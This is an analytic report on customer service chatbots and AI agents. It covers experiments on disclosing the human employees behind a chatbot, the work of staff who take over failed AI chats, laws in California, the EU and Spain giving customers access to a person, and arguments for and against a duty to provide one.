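The experiment provides stronger evidence on the tool's overall effect than on this suspicion. According to its *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the company gave agents access to the tool at different times between December 2020 and November 2021, and agents' characteristics did not predict when they got it. But the experiment did not randomize which customers met a failing chatbot or how fast the human replied afterwards.

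The share of AI suggestions that agents used word for word fell by about two percentage points after a chatbot had failed to understand a customer. Agents may have trusted the tool less after seeing other software fail, or they may have realised that the customer was tired of dealing with machines.

To convince customers that a person is there, a company would probably do better to have the employee open with something specific, such as the disputed amount and what the chatbot got wrong, than to make customers wait by delaying replies. The message would also show customers that they don't need to explain the problem again. The experiment didn't test such messages, and customers may stop treating them as proof of a person as AI agents get better at writing them.

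One suggestion in the appendices is to tell customers that AI helps the employee but does not replace them. That would be honest, but customers might still give the employee little credit, as participants did in the experiment on medical advice.

Customers who had complained before about the same problem gained little from AI-assisted replies, which gave them more information but no more solutions. In one case, a customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries because the company had opened a new warehouse. The employee could explain this and offer credits, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution". Reaching a person did not help because the employee could not fix the cause of the problem.

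### Telling customers about the people behind a chatbot

At some companies, employees answer through the chatbot without the customer knowing. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a company reveals this. Their field experiment involved 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company in February 2019. All of them met "Lisa, an automated chatbot". It replied by itself only when it identified the customer's request with more than 95% confidence. Otherwise, an employee approved or edited its suggested reply, or wrote a new one. Employees stepped in during 61% of chats.

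The researchers randomly varied two messages. The first appeared at the start and told customers that a human colleague would read their message and reply if the chatbot didn't know the answer. The second appeared when an employee stepped in. Some customers could see both messages, and some saw neither.

| When the chatbot mentioned a human colleague | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat | Employee time per chat (minutes) |
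|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| At the start | 8.8 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| Both | 8.9 | 1.26 | 1.05 |

Customers who learned about the employees at the start wrote longer, more natural messages. A separate online experiment suggests that they wanted to make a good impression on whoever might be reading. A customer might type "wrong bill" to a machine but write a greeting and a full sentence to a person. The 2019 chatbot handled full sentences less well, so it passed more messages to employees.

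Longer messages can't explain all the extra work. When customers learned about the employee only as the employee stepped in, their messages were barely longer on average, but employees still sent 38% more replies than when the chatbot never mentioned the employee. Perhaps customers asked more questions once they knew a person was reading.

Gnewuch and colleagues read the chats and found no significant difference in how fully the company solved customers' problems, despite the extra work. Customers who learned about the employees at the start were slightly more negative in tone. They were also more likely to ask for an employee, but only 3.3% of all chats contained such a request. This is some reassurance for companies that fear getting many requests. However, employees were already stepping in during most chats, whether or not the customer asked, so a company whose chatbot seldom brings in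 a person should expect more requests.

Disclosure probably has fewer drawbacks with current AI agents, because they handle full sentences easily and may even benefit when a customer explains the problem properly. Customers might still ask more questions if they knew a person was there, and the company would have to pay for the time to answer them.

Efficiency aside, companies also have a strong reason to disclose when employees read chatbot messages. Presenting such a service as automated misleads embarrassed customers who chose the chatbot to avoid telling a person.

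Telling customers early that they can reach an employee may also prevent some anger. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an experiment with imagined service encounters in which customers were more aggressive if they learned of this option only after a chatbot had failed. Knowing about it from the start may make customers feel able to deal with a failure.

### The people who take over

A company that relies on people to take over failed AI chats also has to consider how the work affects them. It could give the job to specialists or, as Alibaba did, combine it with ordinary customer service. Wang and colleagues expect specialists to spot trouble sooner and step in more willingly. But specialists would spend their days with customers already frustrated by the AI, which could exhaust them, and they might gradually lose the skills that ordinary chats maintain. Combining the jobs keeps those skills in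 use, but workers busy with other customers may notice trouble too late. The experiment didn't test these predictions about specialists because it included only the combined job.

AI assistance can also affect how employees feel about their work. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, studied employees of a meal delivery company. Those who worked only in chat reported feeling better after they got AI assistance, especially the newer and weaker performers. Those who also worked in other channels felt worse. The researchers attribute this to a change in their point of comparison, since employees used to help with chats may have found work without it more frustrating.

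A worker who handles only the cases AI couldn't solve might have a similar experience, since AI handles the easy cases that would have made the day more pleasant. Neither study measured this directly. Alibaba's experiment lasted 17 days, and suitable chats were a small part of each worker's day, so any exhaustion from dealing with one angry customer after another would have had little time to appear.

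Pay may also matter. Alibaba paid its workers per chat and multiplied their pay for unsuitable chats by a quality bonus. Wang and colleagues describe pay for suitable chats as depending only on volume. If the bonus didn't apply to those chats, a worker who spent ten extra minutes calming a frustrated customer earned nothing more and had less time for chats that did pay a bonus. This can't explain why workers tried harder in technical escalations, which paid the same, but it would have given them little reason to spend extra time on a frustrated customer. Companies that want workers to resolve problems their software couldn't handle could start by paying for the time this takes.

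## Laws that give customers access to a person

Companies mostly decide whether customers can reach a person. A few recent laws limit that freedom, though less than some news reports suggest. California will require large companies to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or to book an appointment instead. The European right that journalists reported in July 2026 covers only financial services. Neither law requires the person to have the authority to solve the customer's problem.

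### Who can ask for a person in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026) applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. A draft from April covered only companies that used a chatbot. The final law applies whether or not a company uses AI, so it also covers a company that answers every call with an employee but makes callers wait an hour.

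The law places no duties on public bodies, so it does not help a claimant whose benefit has stopped. It protects California residents, identified by the address on their account. This could exclude people who have no account, such as the person in the CFPB's records who received a collection notice for a debt they did not owe. The law also excludes free services, and its wording may exclude paid subscriptions to services that also have a free version, such as some music apps.

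The law also exempts consumer reporting agencies, lines reserved for other businesses, and telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's own rules. Hospitals are exempt for almost everything they discuss with patients, including billing. Yet Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the bill, had named utilities and health care among the services where failing to reach a person could have serious consequences.

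A company must not present a chatbot as a human, and it must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to think otherwise. California's 2018 bot law applies only when someone intends to deceive people to influence a sale or a vote. The new rule applies whatever the company intends, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the April draft. The new rule doesn't cover the reverse case, in which employees answer as "Lisa, an automated chatbot" and the customer never finds out.

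### What a company must do after a request

During business hours, a company must give customers a "simple" way to ask for a person on every channel where it provides service. It complies if customers can ask through commonly understood commands, menu choices or spoken requests. The June version of the bill also required this feature to be "clear and conspicuous", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The final text omits those words, so a chatbot that transfers anyone who types "agent" might comply without ever mentioning the option. Customers would then again have to know the right phrase.

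The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to set a specific time within one business day when a person will call. Lee (2026), in *Customer Service Wait Times*, reported that the law "mandates" a connection within 15 minutes, although the article later mentions the appointment option. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026), which is based on the governor's announcement, describes the duty more accurately as a good-faith effort.

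The April draft let the customer choose between waiting and making an appointment, but the enacted law does not. If the bank customer with the disputed charge asked for a person on a Friday afternoon, the bank would probably comply with the law by offering a call on Monday, even if an employee was free on Friday.

The law also defines "good faith" generously, as using commercially reasonable and practicable standards that are "designed and intended to achieve compliance". A company with a sensible staffing plan could therefore comply even on a day when customers wait 40 minutes. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies, computer outages and unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control.

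After the customer reaches someone, the company must make a good-faith effort to keep each further wait below 15 minutes and the total below an hour. The total includes time in "escalation queues", which matters at companies where the first employee has to transfer the customer to someone who can approve a refund.

The 15-minute rule doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour. A company that has no phone line on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to open one if customers can promptly reach a person in another way. A company that serves customers online and has a phone line must display the number clearly on its website.

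The 15 minutes start only when the customer asks for a person. A customer might argue with a chatbot for half an hour before asking, and already be very frustrated when someone takes over, like the customers in Alibaba's emotional escalations. The April draft was stricter about phone calls answered by a chatbot, requiring the company to try to provide a person within 15 minutes of the start of the call.

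The law requires only that the person be an employee or contractor who provides customer service. It doesn't require the chatbot to pass on what the customer has explained, or the person to have any authority. The bank's customer would probably have reached a person much sooner under this law, but that person could still have promised to open a dispute and then failed to open it.

### How five minutes became 15

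Zbur introduced the bill in January 2026 as a statement of intent, and by March it contained a five-minute limit. The table compares three versions of the bill.

| | March 2026 | April 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | Good-faith effort to stay within 1 hour | Good-faith effort to stay within 1 hour |
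| Process for complaints about not reaching a person | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000, for repeated violations | $10,000 | $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one |

The March version also required certain companies to offer a phone line. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of industry groups against the bill, called this unprecedented and objected that it would apply even to free services. The legislature removed the phone requirement and excluded free services.

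InternetWorks, an association of internet companies, argued that offering a chatbot to even a few users could oblige a company to provide human support to all its users, which would discourage companies from using AI. This objection applies more to the early drafts than to the final law, which imposes the same duties on a large company whether or not it uses a chatbot.

The industry groups still opposed the bill after these changes. When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered it in June, its opponents included associations of banks, insurers, car rental companies and debt collectors. The Assembly had already passed it by 56 votes to 16.

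### The dispute over time limits

In *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a comment on the bill's March version, Reason Foundation argued that a five-minute limit ignored routine changes in demand. For example, 20 employees can handle 120 ten-minute conversations an hour. If 100 customers ask for a person in a normal hour, few wait long. But if a price rise appears on everyone's bill and 200 customers ask at a steady rate over an hour, 80 will be waiting at the end of it, and the last of them will wait 40 minutes.

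| Longest acceptable wait | Employees needed in the busy hour |
|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 27 |
| 5 minutes | 31 |

With the higher limit, the company would need only seven of the eleven extra employees, and with appointments it might need none. Once demand returned to normal, the original 20 employees could call back the 80 waiting customers within about four hours. The enacted law therefore largely answers Reason Foundation's objection about demand, but it does so by letting companies make customers wait for an appointment instead of on the phone. That delay is acceptable for a question about a bill, but a customer whose card has stopped working abroad needs help sooner.

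Opponents also argued that time limits would make service worse. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition predicted that employees would rush, make mistakes and handle personal data less carefully. InternetWorks predicted that employees would put speed ahead of solving the customer's problem. The law limits how long customers wait, not how long employees spend with them, so a company can comply by hiring more people. But if it doesn't hire, the easiest way to shorten the queue is to shorten conversations. The risk is plausible, but the objections quoted by the two committees include no measurements of errors or fraud.

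The coalition argued more convincingly that a secure website can be faster and safer than a phone call when customers have to prove their identity. They may need to upload documents, and call recordings can contain a lot of sensitive information. This is a good argument against requiring phone lines, but the final law doesn't require them. It is a weaker argument against letting customers ask for a person in a chat.

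The bill's sponsor, the trade union Communications Workers of America District 9, replied that people who can't reach help may put their health or employment at risk, and that chatbots leave customers in loops of scripted answers. The union has a stake in the bill because requiring human agents also protects customer service jobs, an argument its letter makes openly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes chatbots as increasingly common and adds that "everybody hates them".

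That analysis also cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Of those, 12% would wait more than five minutes and another 16% would wait 11 minutes or more, so fewer than a quarter of all respondents said they would wait longer than five minutes. If people behave as they said they would, many customers will give up well before the 15 minutes are over, and the company may have complied with the law without helping them.

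Reason Foundation proposed dropping time limits and requiring companies to resolve customers' problems effectively, whether with people or software. This would reward companies with good AI agents and penalise those that quickly transfer customers to employees who can't help. But someone would have to define "resolved", and companies' usual measures count customers who give up as successes. A company that solved 95% of problems might also meet the standard while leaving customers with the other 5% unable to reach a person.

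### Fines without records

Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, and customers can't sue under it. A fine of $10,000 is 0.002% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers. The penalties become serious only if prosecutors can count each customer as a separate violation, which the law doesn't specify. The maximum for 1,000 customers would then be almost $10 million, or 2% of that company's revenue.

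Prosecutors may struggle to prove that many violations. Reason Foundation criticised the March version because companies did not have to record or report how quickly they responded, which left the attorney general to rely on consumers' complaints. The final law doesn't require such records either, and the legislature removed the duty to have a complaints process. Even proof of long waits might not be enough, because a company could answer that it had followed reasonable standards.

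### The European right reported in July 2026

New EU rules on the right to speak to a human cover financial products, so they don't give someone whose new camera arrives broken the right to speak to the shop. *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026), published by the Irish radio station Newstalk on 3 July 2026, reported that shoppers would soon have the right to speak to someone by phone instead of using a chatbot. *Irish consumers buying financial products can insist on speaking to a human* (The Irish Times, 2026) described the rules more accurately.

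*Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (European Parliament and Council, 2023) covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as online or by phone, meaning banking, credit, insurance, personal pensions, investments and payments. Consumers can request human intervention when they deal with a company through a fully automated online interface, such as a chatbot or automated financial advice. This intervention isn't necessarily a phone call.

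This right is part of the Directive's rules on "adequate explanations", which do not apply where another EU law on a particular product already requires such explanations. The Directive gives the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance as examples. Many people who buy these products will therefore have to rely on those laws, which may not offer the same access to a person. The new right may be more useful for products such as payment accounts. *EU distance marketing directive transposed into Irish law*, by the law firm William Fry, describes the Irish version as a "safety net" for consumers whom the more specific rules don't already protect.

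The person's job is also limited. According to a European Parliament summary, consumers can ask for human intervention to better understand how the contract would affect their finances. An employee who clearly explained a bank's dispute policy might therefore satisfy the Directive without opening the customer's dispute. CMS Law-Now's *EU publishes directive on distance financial services contracts in Official Journal* (2023) adds that a person must be available before the contract, during it and at renewal.

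Member states had to adopt national laws implementing the Directive by 19 December 2025 and apply them from 19 June 2026. Ireland missed both dates and signed its regulations on 30 June, according to Matheson's *Ireland's new distance financial services rules*. Each country sets its own penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. In Ireland, the consumer protection authority or the central bank can prosecute companies, as McCann FitzGerald's *Click, Cancel, Comply* explains.

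A broader European right is still only a possibility. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) reported that a European Commission review had found a gap, because consumers have no right across all sectors to insist on human contact when they deal with a chatbot. In June 2025 it was unclear whether the Commission would try to close the gap. It could do so through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on online consumer protection that it scheduled to propose in late 2026. The European Parliament and member states' governments would still have to approve the proposal, so it could not help customers for some time.

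### Reaching a person and having a decision reviewed

European data protection law contains an older right to human intervention, which applies to decisions rather than conversations. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes entirely on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. National or EU law can also authorise such decisions, but that law must contain its own safeguards.

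Unlike a right to contact a person, a right to human review applies only after a decision has been made. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant can ask for a person to review the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, but the applicant may never speak to the reviewer.

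The customer with the disputed charge, by contrast, had no decision to contest, because nobody had opened the dispute. A right to contact a person would have been more useful, if that person could open it. Many ordinary complaints also fall outside Article 22 because the effects are too small. A wrongly charged late fee of €20, for example, probably isn't "similarly significant".

Article 22 also applies only if software makes the decision alone. A company can avoid it by having an employee make the final decision, as PSG did with its AI interviews, though the employee must do more than approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even when the lender formally decides.

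Neither kind of right guarantees a different result. Someone who exercises both might speak with one employee and be refused again by another.

### Rules for food delivery, a Spanish deadline and a US bill

Another California law, AB 578, applies only to food delivery platforms. Since January 2026, they have had to let customers reach a person when the automated system can't resolve their problem. Under AB 1609, by contrast, a customer can ask for a person without trying the chatbot first. But AB 578 also requires a full refund when an order never arrives or the wrong one does. Customers may value that clear right to a refund more than the right to talk to a person.

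Spain's Law 10/2025 sets stricter time limits. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications, and bars them from relying on automated systems alone. Customers who phone can ask for a person, and companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average. They must also respond to complaints within 15 working days. The law came into force in December 2025, but companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt.

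The 95% target is another way to deal with changing demand. A company can miss it for a few customers on a bad day without breaking the law, but unlike a company in California, it can't rely on good intentions if it is slow all year. Under the Spanish deadline for complaints, customers should also have an answer by a set date, even if the first person they reach can't give one.

In the United States, no federal law gives customers a general right to a person. Two senators proposed a bill in 2025 that would make call-centre agents disclose where they are and whether they are AI. It would also let customers ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in June 2026 that federal efforts had not yet succeeded. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by the time its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

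### How the laws compare

| Law | Who can use it, and when | Time limit | What the person must be able to do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Customers of large private companies, on request | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day (good-faith effort) | Provide customer service, with no set powers | Public prosecutors |
| EU, Directive 2023/2673 | Consumers using automated tools for some financial services, on request | None in minutes | Explain the contract | National authorities |
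| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Customers of large companies and basic services, on request | 3 minutes on average for 95% of requests by phone | Deal with enquiries and complaints | Consumer authorities |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | People affected by a significant decision that software made alone | Usually one month for a reply | Change the decision, according to regulators' guidelines | Data protection authorities and courts |

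The laws with the shortest time limits specify the least about the person's authority. Only the GDPR, under its guidelines, requires someone who can change a decision, and it allows that person weeks to respond. None of these laws guarantees a customer with an urgent problem, such as a wrongly blocked card, quick access to someone who can fix it.

### Early signs of compliance

Nobody can measure compliance with AB 1609 before it takes effect, and the European right to human intervention has applied only since June 2026, so for now the best evidence is how companies are preparing. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys, which sell customer service software, are building handovers to employees into their AI products. Zendesk has also stopped charging for conversations that a human finishes.

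That change removes one small cost of handing a customer over, but the employee's time costs far more. If Zendesk earns money only when its AI finishes a conversation, it also has a reason to design the AI to finish as many as possible. With the new handover features, companies will be able to comply, but they may not make it easy to ask for a person.

Researchers or prosecutors could test compliance by posing as customers. They could record whether the chatbot mentions that a person is available, which words it recognises as a request for one, how long the connection takes and whether the person can solve the problem. Prosecutors may be able to get waiting times without a test, because many companies' phone and chat systems already record them. But those records would start when a customer asks for a person, so they would leave out customers who never found out how to ask.

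## Arguments for and against a duty to provide a person

A duty to provide a person costs money and can make other customers wait, so it needs a justification. Its defenders argue that a person can correct mistakes the software can't detect, answer for a decision, recognise the customer as a fellow human being, and help people whom automation serves badly. They also argue that the duty stops companies from saving money by wasting customers' time. An argument depends on the failings of today's software if it would no longer apply to an AI agent that solved every case.

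Most of the academic debate concerns a right to a human decision rather than a right to talk to a person. *The right to human decision* distinguishes between a right to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI in advance, and a ban on using machines for certain decisions. Only a ban would force customers who prefer a machine, such as those with an embarrassing request, to deal with a person. The fact that some people prefer machines is therefore a weak argument against a duty to offer a person.

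### Mistakes the software can't see

Every automated system has to handle cases its designers did not foresee, and it often cannot detect its own mistakes. A person who hears the customer's account may notice the mistake, so the customer should be able to reach one.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses a case that seems to support this argument. Catherine Taylor, in Arkansas, did not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one person made the effort to look into it.

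Huq, a law professor, nevertheless rejects the argument as a basis for a right against the state. He argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, and that letting people overrule the machines can make the results worse. For example, studies found that predictions of reoffending became less accurate overall when probation officers overrode the tools that made them. Huq also expects people's wealth and education to be better predictors of whether they appeal than the strength of their case.

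Suppose an AI agent refuses 300 refunds, 30 of them wrongly, and everyone it refused asks for a person. The reviewer corrects 24 of the 30 mistakes but also refunds 27 of the 270 customers who had no valid claim. The review creates three more mistakes than it corrects. If the wronged customers were less likely to appeal than the others, the result would be worse.

But Huq's evidence comes from courts and probation, where the task is to predict what someone will do. An employee handling a refund has to find out what has already happened, and the customer often knows something that the company's records don't show. Leniency is also less risky with refunds, because a large company that wrongly refunds $125 loses only that amount, while a defendant wrongly released on bail may commit a violent crime.

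Huq argues that a person adds little when the rules fix in advance which facts matter. That is true only if the company has the facts right. A company that refunds undelivered parcels will still wrongly refuse a customer if the driver recorded a delivery that never took place.

Huq would rather improve the system for everyone than correct one case at a time, and he suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". This is a good aim for a company whose AI agent makes the same mistake thousands of times. However, the company must first learn about the mistake, and Huq accepts that individual cases can help reveal a wider problem.

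If an AI agent solved every case, failures by AI would no longer justify a duty to provide a person. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judges in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, but they expect the argument from error to "wear thin as technology evolves". Someone would still have to check that the agent solved every case, but independent auditors could do much of this without a person being provided for every customer.

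A person also can't correct a mistake without the authority to do so. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a set of non-binding principles, describes a patient who went without pain relief because a hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's. She found out what had happened, but the doctors were afraid to override the software. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, Elliott (2026) reports a more ordinary case, in which a reader accepted the wrong date for a doctor's appointment because the employee kept repeating the same phrase when she tried to correct it.

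These cases are an objection to providing staff who have no power to act, and the White House tries to address it by asking organisations to ensure that a reviewer's new decision takes effect throughout the system and reverses the consequences of the old one. This makes the duty more expensive to fulfil, because employees who can spend the company's money need more training and supervision than employees who read from a script.

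### Someone who answers for the decision

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, defends human judges on grounds that don't depend on their accuracy. His argument about answerability runs roughly as follows:

1. People have reason to want a serious decision about them to come from someone who stands behind it.
2. Standing behind a decision means weighing the reasons and committing oneself to it, which AI systems can't do.
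3. The people who designed or bought an AI system can answer for using it, but they did not make the decision in the individual case.
4. A person should therefore make the decision.

This explains why someone who loses in court may still value having had a human judge. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even though they knew the judge might make more errors.

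He also argues that people should be given the actual reasons for a decision. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies, for example, was often right, but it relied on the snow in the pictures rather than the animals. An AI agent may likewise write a persuasive explanation for refusing a claim that it refused for some other reason.

Huq replies that people's reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a machine's, and that governments make many decisions without giving reasons at all. This weakens the case for holding machines to a special standard of explanation. It doesn't fully answer Tasioulas's point about responsibility, because a judge who explains a decision badly can still be held responsible for it.

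The argument would hold even if an AI agent solved every case, but it is much weaker for a call centre than for a courtroom. An employee who applies a refund policy usually didn't write it and may have no power to depart from it, so they exercise little personal judgment that they could answer for. The company can take responsibility for a refund in other ways, such as giving the customer a case number and a written decision, and paying compensation when it breaks a promise. These would have helped the customer with the disputed charge more than an employee's name.

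In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. Accuracy may be all that matters in a diagnosis, and patients may not care whether a person or a machine provides it. With a criminal sentence, how the court reaches the decision matters too. A missing refund is usually more like the diagnosis, since the customer wants the right amount of money. But if the bank refuses because it thinks the customer is lying, it is also judging the customer, who then has a better claim to an answer from a person.

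### Being recognised by another person

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judgment on the grounds of democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, so that they could in principle swap places with the defendant. A juror can think that they might have ended up in the dock, but a machine can't face prison. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

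In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that swapping places makes mercy possible and that nobody can automate mercy. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) make a similar point about solidarity. A court could program an AI to pass the same lenient sentence as a compassionate judge, but the sentence would not express one vulnerable person's sympathy for another. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, even a correct decision by an AI can be an injustice, because no moral agent has taken responsibility for it.

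Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that the ability to swap places is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends in other ways. For example, judges who could face the same punishment have a reason not to be cruel, but a legislature could forbid an AI judge to impose cruel sentences. This answers the argument if role reversal is only a safeguard, but it doesn't address Susienka's view that something is missing even when the outcome is right.

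Huq questions whether people really find human decision-makers more respectful. A welfare official who judges a claimant in a few minutes can be humiliating, and the claimant might avoid that with a machine. He also points out that mercy is discretionary, so it is an odd basis for a right. Both points are reasonable, though the first is a better argument for letting claimants choose than for assigning them a machine.

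Little of the democratic argument applies to refunds. A shop doesn't act in the name of its customers as a court acts in the name of citizens, and an employee in an overseas call centre may never be able to buy from the shop. A more modest wish for a human listener may still apply, and people showed that wish in their choices in the experiments on sympathy.

The wish to be heard by a person would remain even if AI agents were perfect. It is also an exception to the rule that a person without authority adds nothing, since someone who can't approve a refund can still listen. But Huq suspects that the demand for a human may be little more than a matter of taste, which the next generation might not share. He is probably right about customers who only want a delivery date.

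### People whom automation serves badly

An AI agent can work well on average and still fail the same people every time. Suppose it fails in 2% of contacts. If the failures are random, a customer who contacts the company ten times has about an 18% chance of at least one failure and almost no chance of ten failures. But if the agent fails because it can't understand the speech of 2% of customers, the average is the same and those customers never get help.

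An organisation arguably owes a usable service to everyone it serves. Some people can't use the automated one through no fault of their own, and a person can often help them. The White House gives examples from public services. Colorado required people applying for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone, and many lost access because no human alternative was readily available. Software that compares signatures on postal ballots works less well for some voters with disabilities, hyphenated names or changed names, so voters and election officials in much of the country can correct mismatches.

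These examples show that exclusion happens but not how often, and none of them involves customer service by AI agents. They suggest that companies should test a fallback on the people who struggle with the automated system, who, as the White House notes, may need a person most.

These customers don't always need a person, however. A deaf customer may prefer text to a phone call. Someone who speaks little English may do better with an AI agent that speaks their language than with an employee who doesn't, and someone who needs an hour to explain a problem may prefer software that never gets impatient. But even an AI agent that solved every case it received wouldn't help people who couldn't reach it, such as customers without a smartphone when the agent is in an app, so this argument for a duty to provide a person would still partly hold.

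Huq's worry about who appeals is especially serious here, because a right that people have to ask for may mostly help those who are good at asking. Elliott describes the case of Amy Pollick, who lost $125 when hackers emptied her PayPal account. The company's chatbot offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time it repeated the offer. She also wrote to PayPal's executive office and got no reply. PayPal returned her money after Elliott, a consumer advocate with a nationally syndicated column, contacted the company. Few customers have that kind of help. If companies had to offer a person when the software was failing, less would depend on the customer's persistence.

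Customers who reach a person may also face inconsistency and prejudice. Tasioulas cites a study of the US asylum system that found one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although applications were assigned at random. Huq notes that differences between federal judges' sentences grew sharply after the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion in 2005, and that some studies also found wider racial disparities. Refunds could depend on who answers the phone, and customers with a foreign accent might do worse.

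In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) warn against treating human failings as a reason for machines to take over, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations. A simpler answer for most refunds is that a duty adds the option of a person without removing the AI, and the company can check whether either one treats some groups worse.

### Customers' time and companies' money

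Using a chatbot instead of an employee saves a company money but may take more of its customers' time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes people losing time on a problem that a person could easily have solved in five minutes. A company that controls how hard it is to get help has little reason to make it easier if customers bear the burden and can't easily go elsewhere. The law should therefore shift more of that burden to the company.

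A chatbot saves a company an estimated $0.70 per interaction, which is worth about two minutes to customers who value their time at $20 an hour. If the chatbot wastes more than two minutes of their time on average, they lose more than the company gains. Both sides gain if it saves customers a long wait on the phone.

In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, Doctorow (2026) describes customer service at most large companies as a war of attrition. He argues that bad service saves money only when customers can't leave, since a company with real competitors would lose them. His argument applies better to a bank or an internet provider than to a shoe shop.

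A duty to provide a person has one economic advantage over a general instruction to improve service, because it makes delay a burden on the company as well as the customer. An employee costs the company money for every minute a dispute lasts, whereas an AI agent can keep a customer talking for almost nothing.

A duty to provide a person may not be enough, because call centres frustrated customers long before AI. Doctorow thinks companies employ many of their call-centre workers mainly so that customers have someone to get angry at, and he sees a perverse moral case for letting software take the abuse. If the duty only created more such jobs, it would make workers miserable without helping customers.

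An AI agent that solved every case would waste nobody's time, but a company could instruct even a highly capable agent to refuse refunds the company owes, just as it could instruct its employees to. The concern about wasting customers' time therefore supports a duty to pay customers what they are owed without delay at least as much as it supports a duty to provide a person.

### Who pays and who waits

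Opponents of a duty argue that customers would pay for the extra staff. InternetWorks told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that imposing the same level of support on every service would lead to higher prices or fewer services. The size of any price increase would depend on how many customers ask for a person and how long their cases take.

In Tannenbaum's trial, a conversation with an employee cost $3.40. If customers contacted a company twice a year and one contact in five went to a person, the staff would cost about $1.36 per customer per year, or about $4 if those contacts took three times as long as an ordinary chat. A bank could easily afford this, but a cheap subscription service might not. These estimates are rough because Tannenbaum's figure comes from sales chats.

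Customers who never need help would subsidise those who do. This is less unfair than it sounds, because few people know in advance whether they will need help, for example after their bank blocks their card by mistake. The extra cost works like a small insurance premium. The comparison with insurance is weaker for customers who could have used the AI agent but didn't want to.

A company could instead charge the people who ask for a person. According to Elliott, Frontier Airlines charges up to $25 per passenger each way for help from an agent at the airport. Such a fee discourages unnecessary requests, but passengers who can't use the website also have to pay it, and the airline earns more from it when the website is bad. Elliott wants the law to forbid these fees.

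Queues are a more serious problem than prices. One of Elliott's readers points out that many people call to ask for information that is already on the company's website. Suppose a company's staff can handle 60 conversations an hour, and 50 customers have problems that only a person can solve. If another 20 customers ask for a person out of preference, ten people will still be waiting at the end of the hour. They may include someone stranded abroad without a working card, because someone who wanted to change an address was served first.

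A right to a human judge is of little use to someone who will wait ten years for one. Ober and Tasioulas, who support a right to a human decision, acknowledge court backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Huq argues more generally that each additional procedure uses resources that could have helped someone else.

Doctorow replies that companies with good chatbots have nothing to fear, because customers will freely choose to use the chatbots. This is probably too optimistic in the short run, because gatekeeper aversion and memories of bad chatbots could keep customers asking for a person even after the chatbots improve.

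A better answer is to serve people in order of need. The White House suggests that organisations provide more human help where the automated system has more power over people's rights and access to services, and provide it immediately when a delay would do harm. But if the AI agent ranks customers by need, it may put someone it has misunderstood at the back of the queue.

### From official decisions to a refund

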